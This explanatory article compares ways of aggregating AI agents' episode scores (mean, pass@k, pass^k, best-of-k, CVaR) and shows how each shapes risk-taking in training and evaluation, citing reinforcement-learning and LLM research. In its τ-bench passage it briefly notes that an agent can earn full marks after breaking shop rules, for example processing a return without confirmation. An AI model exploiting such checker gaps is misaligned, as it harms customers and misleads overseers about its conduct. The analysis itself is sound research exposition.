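# How optimistic and pessimistic aggregation of episode scores shapes risk-taking in AI agents

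## What are the rules for combining an agent's episode scores?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking one action after another, such as moving a robot arm, writing and running code, or looking up a customer's order. Most agents act partly at random, and many of their surroundings are random too, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it an hour later. Anyone who trains or tests such an agent therefore gets several scores for one task and needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one number. The usual rule is to take the average. Other rules use only the best score, only the worst, or the average after discarding some scores. An optimistic rule gives more weight to the higher scores than the average does, and a pessimistic rule gives more weight to the lower ones. The choice of rule affects both training, which pushes an agent toward whatever behaviour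 scores highest under the rule, and testing, which uses the rule to rank agents.

### Episodes, policies and advantages

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An episode, or attempt, is one complete try at a task, ending in a score. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, the standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. "Expected" means average, so this goal already includes an aggregation rule.

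An episode's score often comes from a checker, which is a program or judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. In each episode, the agent chats with a customer simulated by another language model, and reads and edits records in a database. When the chat ends, the checker compares the database with the one correct outcome and looks for the required facts in the agent's replies. The attempt scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The database responds the same way every time, so attempts at the same task differ only because the two language models word things differently. An agent can still score 1 after breaking the shop's rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

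To learn from scores, many systems use a policy gradient, a training method that makes actions more likely in proportion to how much better than a baseline they scored. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the direction of the update as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The advantage A is the score of the action or attempt minus the baseline, and it weights that action in the update. Suppose four attempts at one task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the baseline is their mean, 0.25, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the successful attempt's actions more likely and the failed attempts' actions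 less likely. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

### The rules, with one example

Consider two strategies for the same task. A cautious strategy always scores 0.6. A bold strategy scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. (Think of a coding agent that can either patch the symptom of a bug, for partial credit, or rewrite the faulty module.)

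The mean of n scores is their sum divided by n, and it approaches the expected score E[R] as n grows. The expected score is 0.6 for the cautious strategy and 0.3 for the bold one.

Best-of-k, or max@k, is the expected highest score among k independent attempts:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1, \dots, R_k)\right]$$

The cautious strategy's best score is 0.6 however many attempts it gets. The bold strategy needs only one success, and all k of its attempts fail with probability 0.7^k, so its expected best-of-k score is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.51 for two attempts and 0.657 for three. Extra attempts help only a strategy whose scores vary, so the cautious strategy is ahead at k = 2 but behind at k = 3.

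On pass-or-fail tasks, best-of-k goes by the name pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularised the measure for models that write programs, crediting earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. They point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of the k programs. A user without such tests has no way to make that pick.

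Yao and colleagues proposed the opposite measure for customer service, where one good answer in eight is not much use. Their pass^k, or all-of-k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The gap between the two measures widens quickly as k grows. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid (2025) gives the example of an agent that handles 70% of flight changes correctly. At k = 3, its pass@k is about 0.97 and its pass^k is about 0.34.

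Both measures need a pass mark, and for graded scores the choice of mark can decide which strategy scores higher on both. If 0.5 counts as a pass, the cautious strategy always passes, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 1. If only a perfect score counts, both are 0. The bold strategy has p = 0.3 under either mark, so at k = 3 its pass@k is 0.657 and its pass^k is 0.027. The graded counterpart of pass^k needs no pass mark because it takes the expected lowest score among k attempts.

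Drop-worst averages the scores that remain after the lowest m of n go out:

$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} R_{(i)}, \qquad R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$$

If an agent makes four bold attempts, its lowest score can be dropped and the other three averaged. On average, 1.2 attempts succeed, and the dropped score is a failure unless all four succeed, which happens with probability 0.0081. The expected result is (1.2 − 0.0081)/3, or about 0.40, which is still lower than the expected result for cautious attempts.

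In its strong form drop-worst keeps only a small top fraction. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, trained a network to search for formulas that fit a dataset, a job where only the best formula matters in the end. Their objective is the average score among episodes at or above a threshold:

$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta;\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \ge R_\varepsilon\right]$$

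with the threshold R_ε placed so that a fraction ε of episodes lies above it. For the bold strategy, the best 40% of outcomes consists of the 30% that score 1 plus another 10% that score 0. Their average is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and boldness wins. Ties need some care here. Read literally, the formula puts the threshold at 0, every episode clears it, and the average falls back to 0.3. The formula suits continuous scores, where ties are rare; with tied scores one has to split the tie so that exactly 40% of outcomes count. A finite batch also blurs the figure a little: the best four of ten bold attempts average 0.70.

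CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the mirror image: the average of the worst fraction α of scores. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

where q_α is the score that marks off the lowest fraction α, often between 1% and 5%. Since 70% of bold attempts score 0, the bold strategy has a CVaR of 0 for every fraction up to 0.7. With ties split as before, it climbs to 0.125 at α = 0.8 and reaches the mean, 0.3, at α = 1. The cautious strategy has 0.6 throughout.

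Shrinking α to zero gives the strict worst case, the lowest score the policy could get. Under this criterion, which Heger brought to reinforcement learning in 1994, a policy is rated only by its worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is (*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, 2014).

If policies are ranked by their worst possible score, a policy that scores 0 once in a million attempts and 1 in all the others ranks below a policy that always scores 0.01. In the earlier example, this rule gives the cautious policy 0.6 and the risky one 0. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this worst-case limit for a version of CVaR that applies at every step of an episode, where the result depends on which outcomes are possible but not on their probabilities. *Replay For Safety* (2021), citing work by Gaskett, notes that such pessimism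 can do more harm than good.

Apart from the strict worst case, each rule comes down to a set of weights on the sorted scores. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive the weights for best-of-k. Out of n attempts, the i-th lowest gets C(i−1, k−1)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is the share of k-sized subsets in which this attempt is the best. With four attempts, the weights and the bold strategy's expected result look like this:

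| Rule | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Bold strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Average of the worst two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Worst of two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.30 |
| Drop the lowest | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Best of two | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.51 |
| Drop the lowest two | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
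| Best of three | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.657 |
| Best of four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |

The cautious strategy gets 0.6 on every row. A rule can thus be optimistic, even quite optimistic, and still favour caution in this example.

### Estimating pass@k from a record of attempts

Nobody knows p exactly. A tester runs n attempts, counts c successes, and has to estimate pass@k from those. The standard estimate, from Chen and colleagues, is

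$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all subsets of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts and k is 8. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight attempts, and 3,003 of them include neither success, so the pass@8 estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 0.77. For the same 16 attempts, pass@1 is 0.125.

Skipping the counting and putting 0.125 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.66, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, with p = 0.5 and two attempts, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two successes, which average 0.625 when weighted by their probabilities. The standard estimate gives 0, 1 or 1, which average 0.75.

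For pass^k, the corresponding unbiased estimate from Yao and colleagues is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Schmid uses the shortcut (c/n)^k, which is biased upward. With 70 successes in 100 attempts and k = 3, the difference is small (0.343 against 0.339), but with 2 successes in 16 attempts and k = 2, the shortcut gives almost double the unbiased estimate.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k attempts. The attempts must also be independent tries at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n counts the test cases run on a single program instead of the attempts. A program that passes nine of ten test cases would then get a pass@2 of 1, even though it is faulty and is the only attempt.

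### Where a rule can act

Training can apply an aggregation rule through the reward. Walder and Karkhanis jointly transform the scores of all attempts at a task and use the results as rewards in an ordinary policy gradient, which then optimizes for pass@k or best-of-k. Each attempt's reward therefore depends on how the other attempts at that task scored.

A rule can also set how much weight an episode gets in the update, or exclude it entirely. Petersen and colleagues compute the update from only the top fraction of each batch and use the threshold score as the baseline, so an episode that barely qualifies has almost no influence. CVaR training instead learns from the bottom fraction, α. Greenberg and colleagues point out that when α is 5%, this wastes 95% of the batch. Changing an episode's weight differs little from changing its reward, since a policy gradient uses the reward only as a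 weight.

Weighting can also be implicit. Group relative policy optimisation, a common policy gradient method for language models, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that success gets an advantage of about 2.6, whereas if four succeed, each gets an advantage of 1. Lambert describes the effect as favouring tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

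On a test, the rule changes the agent's overall score and rank but not its policy. The test rule need not match the training rule. Petersen and colleagues started from such a mismatch, in which standard training maximised the average score of the formulas while users cared about the best formula.

### Repeated attempts and different tasks

Benchmarks contain many tasks, so scores must also be combined across tasks, and the order of the two steps affects the result. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Calculating pass@100 for each problem and then averaging gives about 0.80, because 100 attempts fail to solve the third problem 61% of the time. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula gives practically 1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM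 Post-Training*, state the general rule that the average of pass@k over tasks never exceeds pass@k calculated from the average success rate. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k on a single problem follows from pass@1 alone. On a set of problems, pass@k adds information because this gap can differ between two models with the same pass@1, giving them different pass@k.

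Suppose one agent always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, while a second agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each task on each attempt. Both have a mean of 0.9, but the second agent has a higher pass@2 (0.99 to 0.9) and a lower pass^2 (0.81 to 0.9).

Schmid interprets pass^3 as the chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests. Those requests would come from three different customers, whereas pass^k, as Yao and colleagues define it, repeats one customer's request. The uneven agent has a pass^3 of 0.9, but it handles three randomly drawn requests in a row with probability 0.73.

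CVaR can reverse the ranking depending on whether it averages over attempts or tasks. Averaging the worst 10% of attempts at each task gives the uneven agent 0.9 and the even agent 0, while averaging the worst 10% of tasks swaps those scores. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) applies CVaR across tasks, for agents that must adapt to a task they cannot identify in advance. This rewards an agent for improving on its hardest tasks, but not specifically for becoming more consistent on any one of them.

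## When does the rule change which behaviour is best?

For four attempts, each rule assigns four weights to the sorted scores. Those weights change with the number of attempts, so for comparing strategies it helps to describe a rule by the weight it gives to each part of a strategy's full range of outcomes. Described this way, the rules belong to a family that economists and actuaries have studied since the 1980s, and their results largely answer when two rules can disagree about which of two strategies is better. They can disagree only if each strategy is more likely than the other to exceed some score, which never happens on a single pass-or-fail task with independent attempts.

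### Weights on the range of outcomes

The quantile Q(u) is the score that a fraction u of a strategy's attempts do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median. Drawing u at random between 0 and 1 and reading off Q(u) gives the score of a random attempt, and the mean is therefore the plain average of Q(u) over all u. Making k independent attempts amounts to drawing k independent values of u. A higher u never gives a lower score, so the best attempt is the one with the highest u. All k draws fall below a given u with probability u^k, and the derivative of u^k is the density of the highest draw. This gives

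$$\text{max@}k = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,k u^{k-1}\,du$$

The same argument from the other end gives the expected worst of k attempts a weight of k(1−u)^(k−1).

Each of these weight curves averages 1, which is the weight the mean gives every outcome. With k = 8, best-of-k gives the median outcome a weight of only 0.06 and the top outcome a weight of 8. The upper half of outcomes carries 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%, of the total weight, and the top tenth carries 57%. Outcomes below roughly the 74th percentile count for less than they would in the mean. The same figures apply to worst-of-eight with the ranking reversed, so the bottom tenth carries 57% of the weight.

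*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every rank. The j-th lowest of k attempts has a bell-shaped or sloping weight curve (a Beta density) centred on the quantile j/(k+1), and any rule with fixed weights on sorted scores is a combination of such curves. For example, dropping the lowest of four attempts and averaging the rest gives quantile u a weight of (4/3)(1 − (1−u)³), which climbs from 0 at the bottom to 4/3 at the top. The worst quarter of outcomes therefore still gets some weight, because a bad attempt is kept when another of the four is worse.

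CVaR gives the worst fraction α of outcomes a weight of 1/α and the rest a weight of zero. A rule that sorts a small group of attempts can only approximate this weighting. Parmas and colleagues tested this approximation on a toy problem with a known answer, where the target was the average of the worst 20% of scores. Larger groups brought the estimated gradient closer to the exact one on average, but also made it noisier.

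### An older theory of choice

Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, transforms the payoffs and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A person who values a second million less than the first will turn down some fair bets. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) instead transforms the probabilities and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

The difference comes from one axiom. Expected utility assumes that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery between Y and Z. Yaari replaced the lottery with a direct blend of the payments. Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives the resulting theorem for payoffs between 0 and 1. Let G(t) be the probability of scoring above t. Preferences satisfy Yaari's axioms exactly when they rank prospects by

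$$V = \int_0^1 f(G(t))\,dt$$

for some continuous function f that never decreases. Economists also speak of rank-dependent utility, a wider family that may transform the payoffs too, and actuaries call such formulas distortion risk measures, since f distorts the probabilities.

The mean corresponds to f(p) = p, best-of-k to f(p) = 1 − (1−p)^k, and worst-of-k to f(p) = p^k. The last two are the formulas for pass@k and pass^k. If t is read as a pass mark, best-of-k is the average of pass@k over all possible pass marks. This average gives the same results as the earlier example for both the bold strategy, which has a 30% chance of clearing any mark, and the cautious one, which always clears marks below 0.6 and never clears higher ones.

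Insurance and finance use the same functions. *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) lists the best-of-k formula, called the "dual-power" transform, among ways to price insurance. Because the outcomes in insurance are losses, putting extra weight on the largest ones makes the insurer cautious, whereas the same formula is optimistic when applied to an agent's scores. *Concave Distortion Semigroups* (Cherny and Filipović, 2011) uses the expected minimum of several independent draws to evaluate trades, which is worst-of-k applied to profits.

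In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to agents that learn the whole distribution of future reward and choose actions by a distorted average of it. One distortion they tried draws u at random and replaces it with u^(1/(1+η)), where a larger η makes the agent more risk-seeking. For a whole number η, this is the same as taking the highest of η + 1 draws. Setting η to 7 therefore scores each action by the best of eight imagined outcomes, even though the agent acts only once.

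Wang's paper also contains two facts that bear directly on which strategies a rule can favour. Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them changes V in the same way, so it makes no difference to the ranking whether a checker marks out of 1 or out of 100. (Squaring the scores can change the ranking, and then even the mean may come out differently.)

Strategy A dominates strategy B if, for every score t, A is at least as likely as B to exceed t. Since f never decreases, no rule, however optimistic, then gives B a higher V than A. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the converse, that if A does at least as well as B under every distortion, then A dominates B. Neither the cautious nor the bold strategy dominates the other, so their ranking can depend on the rule. The cautious one is more likely to exceed any score below 0.6, and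 the bold one is more likely to exceed any score from 0.6 up to 1.

*Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) shows that anyone whose preferences respect dominance and satisfy an independence condition for risks that rise and fall together behaves as if using a weighted sum of quantiles. The result also covers outcomes with several dimensions. A rule outside this family must therefore drop at least one of those conditions. Expected utility, for example, keeps dominance but drops the independence condition.

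### Why pass-or-fail tasks are different

Suppose a strategy passes with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. Its chance of exceeding any mark between 0 and 1 is p, so V is simply f(p). For pass@k and pass^k the slopes are

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,p^k = k p^{k-1}$$

For every k, pass@k and pass^k both strictly increase with a strategy's success rate, which is pass@1. They therefore rank strategies in the same order as pass@1.

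When each attempt either passes or fails, pass@k does not encourage gambling, even though it forgives failures. Risk-seeking means preferring a wider spread of outcomes at the same mean, but the mean of a pass/fail score determines its spread. An attempt that passes with probability p has mean p and variance p(1−p), so two strategies with the same mean have identical distributions of scores. A bold method with a 40% success rate does worse than a cautious one with a 50% success rate, whether the agent gets one try or a hundred.

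The rule does change the size of the difference. Success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 give pass@8 values of 0.9993 and 0.9999, which are too close to distinguish in a test of ordinary length. The same rates give pass^8 values of 0.017 and 0.058.

Training for pass@k on a single task also leaves the best policy unchanged. Barakat and colleagues point out that the gradient of pass@k on any one task is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. This multiplier is never negative, so training for pass@8 moves the policy in the same direction as training for pass@1, but with a different step size. The multiplier is about 7.5 when p is 0.01 and less than one millionth when p is 0.9, so the updates become tiny once the agent usually succeeds.

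The argument relies on four assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- The score takes only two values. With graded scores, a strategy can have a better chance of a high score and a worse chance of a moderate one.
- The attempts are independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a server still accepts an old file format, they tend to succeed or fail together and p no longer determines pass@k.
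- There is only one task. A policy that serves many tasks may have to trade success on one for success on another.
- The score includes every cost that matters. A failed attempt that wipes a database may get the same 0 as a harmless failure.

Graded scores and multiple tasks are simple enough to work through with exact numbers.

### Graded scores

Walder and Karkhanis give a one-dimensional example that resembles driving toward a cliff. Each attempt is a number x drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1, so it rises until the edge at 1 and then drops to 0. Training can change only the mean of the distribution. Moving the mean closer to 1 increases the reward for attempts that stay below the edge, but sends more attempts over it.

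Walder and Karkhanis plot the expected best score for several values of k and find that the best mean moves closer to the edge as k grows. The figures below are our calculation from their definitions, with worst-of-eight added for comparison:

| Rule | Best mean | Attempts over the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Single attempt | 0.86 | 8% |
| Best of eight | 0.97 | 38% |

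With a mean of 0.97, more than a third of attempts go over the edge and earn nothing. That hardly matters under best-of-eight, because all eight go over only about once in 2,400 groups. In every other group, the score comes from the attempt that lands nearest the edge without going over, so losing what would have been the best attempt only lowers the group's score to the next best. Ordinary training counts the full loss from every attempt that goes over.

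The gain from boldness is small here. By the same calculation, moving the mean from 0.86 to 0.97 raises the expected best of eight from about 0.91 to 0.94, but lowers the average score from about 0.66 to 0.52. An agent trained for best-of-eight and then deployed with a single attempt would lose more than a fifth of its average score, and the improvement of about 4% in best-of-eight would not apply.

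Replacing the graded reward with a pass mark removes the effect of k. If an attempt passes when x lies between 0.9 and 1, the chance of passing is highest with a mean of 0.95, halfway between the two limits. By the earlier argument, this mean is best under pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8 alike. But 31% of attempts now go over the edge, even under pass^8, the most pessimistic of these rules. With a pass band from 0.5 to 1, the best mean would be 0.75 and fewer than 1% would go over. On a pass-or-fail task, the pass mark can therefore determine how much risk an agent takes, as one might have expected the aggregation rule to do, and a strict mark can push an agent to take more risk than a forgiving aggregation rule would.

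The example also assumes that the spread is fixed. If training could shrink the standard deviation as well, the agent could place nearly every attempt just short of the edge and score close to 1 under all three rules. Much of an agent's randomness comes from its own policy, and training can usually reduce that part. Where it can do so without hurting performance, much the same behaviour is eventually best under all three rules, and the differences in the table apply only until then.

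Best-of-k can also favour a random mixture of two strategies over either one alone. With two attempts, the cautious strategy has an expected best score of 0.6 and the bold one 0.51. If the agent instead chooses the bold strategy with probability 1/3 on each attempt, independently, the expected best score is about 0.643. At least one attempt scores 1 with probability 0.19, both attempts are bold failures with probability 0.054, and in all other cases the best score is 0.6. Making one cautious attempt and one bold attempt would raise the expected best score to 0.72, but an agent can't guarantee that split when its attempts are independent.

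Expected utility never ranks a mixture above both of its ingredients, so this is a consequence of Yaari's change of axiom. Wang proves the corresponding inequality for insurance, where the premium for a loss that may come from either of two distributions is at least the weighted average of the two separate premiums. He considers this a merit because an insurer who is unsure which distribution applies ought to charge more. For worst-of-k the inequality is reversed, so a mixture never scores above its better ingredient. On a pass-or-fail task, mixing doesn't help under any of these rules because it produces a success rate between those of the two ingredients.

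So far each attempt has consisted of a single choice. In a longer episode that collects reward in stages, the best choice can depend on how much the agent already has. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, after which it chooses between a sure 0.6 and a 30% chance of 1, and its score is the total. Under the mean, the sure 0.6 is better after either toss. Under best-of-three, the highest expected result comes from playing safe after a 1 and gambling after a 0:

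| Plan after the coin toss | Mean | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 1.10 | 1.475 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | 0.95 | 1.482 |
| Gamble only after a 1 | 0.95 | 1.336 |
| Always gamble | 0.80 | 1.343 |

If an attempt starts with a 0, playing safe brings its score to only 0.6, which is unlikely to be the best of three, so the agent gives up little by gambling. With eight attempts, the best plan is to gamble after either toss.

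This is a problem for standard methods, which look for a policy that chooses actions from the current situation alone. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) note that for many goals other than maximising the mean, no policy of that kind is optimal. They therefore let the agent see a running total of its past reward, which they call its stock, and show that this is enough for a range of goals, including CVaR and a risk-seeking counterpart of it. An agent trained under an optimistic or pessimistic rule without such a total may be unable to represent the best behaviour, however long it trains.

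### One policy for many tasks

When one policy has to handle many tasks, the choice of rule can change which policy is best, even if every task is pass-or-fail. For example, one policy might solve each of two tasks with probability 0.5, while another solves one task with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5.

With four attempts at each task, the even policy has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.5^4, or 0.94, on both tasks. The uneven policy has a pass@4 of almost exactly 1 on its strong task and 0.34 on its weak one, for an average of 0.67. The order reverses for pass^4, the probability of succeeding on all four attempts. The even policy has a pass^4 of 0.06, and the uneven policy averages 0.33, nearly all of it from the strong task.

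The slopes from the previous argument explain the reversal. At k = 4, a small increase in success rate raises pass@4 by 2.92 times its size on a task with p = 0.1, but by only 0.004 times its size on a task with p = 0.9. The same small increase therefore raises pass@4 729 times as much on the weak task as on the strong one. For pass^4 the two figures swap, so the strong task has the larger slope.

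Both pass@4 and pass^4 can rank a policy above one with a higher average success rate. A policy with success rates of 0.95 and 0.25 has a higher average than the even policy (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower pass@4 (0.84 against 0.94). A policy with success rates of 0.8 and 0 has a lower average than the even policy (0.4 against 0.5), but its pass^4 is more than three times as high (0.20 against 0.06).

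In this setting, the optimistic rule again favours the policy with more variable results. If each policy attempts both tasks once, the expected number of successes is 1 in either case. The variance is 0.5 for the even policy and 0.18 for the uneven one, because a task's outcome is hardest to predict when its success rate is near one half. Pass@4 selects the even policy because it rewards a moderate chance of success on every task, though it never favours a riskier method on any single task.

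Common training methods contain such preferences too, often without anyone having chosen them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write several methods as the average over tasks of some function g(p), whose slope tells how strongly training weights a task at its current success rate. One of these methods, maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, uses the logarithm of p. Its slope, 1/p, is the sum of the pass@k slopes for all k, each divided by k, and so it combines every degree of optimism at once. Group relative policy optimisation, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, corresponds approximately to g(p) = 2 arcsin √p. That formula assumes very large groups of attempts and leaves out the method's limits on step size. For the two policies above, these functions give:

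| Objective | Even policy | Uneven policy | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 2.92 |
| pass^4 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2.92 | 0.004 |
| Logarithm of p | −0.69 | −1.20 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1.57 | 1.57 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The tie in the last row is a coincidence of the numbers. The arcsine curve is concave below a success rate of p = 0.5 and convex above it, so the same training method rewards a weak agent for spreading its success over tasks and a strong agent for specialising. For example, success rates of 0.3 on each of two tasks score higher than 0.5 on one and 0.1 on the other, but 0.7 on each scores lower than 0.9 and 0.5.

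Sun and colleagues argue that each weighting is optimal for some goal, so the best one depends on which goal the designer picks. Their method weights a task by where its success rate ranks among all tasks and by how many other tasks have similar success rates. This applies quantile weights to tasks instead of attempts.

All these disagreements require a trade-off between tasks. If training can raise the success rate on one task without lowering it on another, every objective in the table goes up. The choice of rule matters when tasks compete for the model's limited capacity or training time, or when an update that helps with one task harms performance on another.

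## What do models learn when best-of-k is the training reward?

Language models that learn from a checker usually train on pass@1, where each attempt earns its own score and the update favours whatever succeeds most often. This raises the success rate, but it can concentrate a model on a few familiar solutions, so extra attempts solve few additional problems. Training on pass@k or best-of-k instead scores a set of attempts by its best member. In experiments, this has produced models that vary their attempts more and solve more problems in 8 or 16 tries, often with a slightly lower chance of success on any single try.

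### Does pass@1 training narrow a model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after pass@1 training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

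Both changes can happen at once because success rates rise on some problems and fall on others. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of 0. When a problem's rate drops from 0.1 to 0, the average success rate hardly changes, but with 128 attempts the problem goes from almost certainly solved to never solved.

Hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes hit it by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On a harder contest, the counts were five of six and four of six. Both models sometimes guessed, at similar rates as far as such small samples can show.

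Lost randomness explains only part of the decline. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, until its output was as varied as the untrained model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's.

Later papers mostly accept these curves but disagree about what they mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and counted a problem as solvable if the model could pass it within 256 attempts. Some unsolvable problems became solvable, but as training went on a larger number became unsolvable, so a falling total can hide real gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes early training as narrowing the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training as able to widen it again.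 According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), concentrating on the favoured solution helps on easy problems, while problems at the edge of the model's ability need continued variety.

Agents that use tools may behave differently from models that solve mathematics problems. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using ordinary pass@1 rewards on 200 questions. They then gave the untrained and trained agents 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first (such as finding the nationality of a film's director), the trained agent solved 81 and the untrained one 77. The trained agent's lead appeared only beyond about four attempts and grew with more attempts, the reverse of the pattern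 in mathematics.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about agents. The four-question lead comes from five questions gained and one lost, and if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. A second set of 100 questions, each needing two unrelated searches, also produced five gains and one loss, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the combined results. But all of these results come from one small trained model, and its pass@1 on the dependent questions fell from 36.3% to 33.5% even though it was trained on pass@1.

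Pass@1 training of small models on mathematics and code often lowers the number of problems they can solve in many attempts. This modest version of the complaint holds despite the dispute. It does not prove that such training can never add an ability, but it is reason enough to try a reward that gives more weight to rare successes.

### The gradient of pass@k

As noted in the previous section, the gradient of pass@k on a task with success rate p is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A success changes the result of a set of k attempts only if all the others fail. The factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the only success.

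With k = 8, the weight is about 5.6 on a task with a success rate of 0.05 and 0.06 on a task with a success rate of 0.5. The weight equals 1 at a success rate of about 0.26, so pass@8 training strengthens the training signal on tasks below that rate and weakens it on tasks above.

The ordinary gradient also depends on p. On average, it equals p(1 − p) times the contrast between successful and failed attempts. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Multiplying it by the pass@k weight gives kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), or 11% for k = 8. Below that success rate, the factor shrinks because successes become too rare to learn from. If the success rate is one in a thousand, 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no successes, and those groups provide no learning signal for any k.

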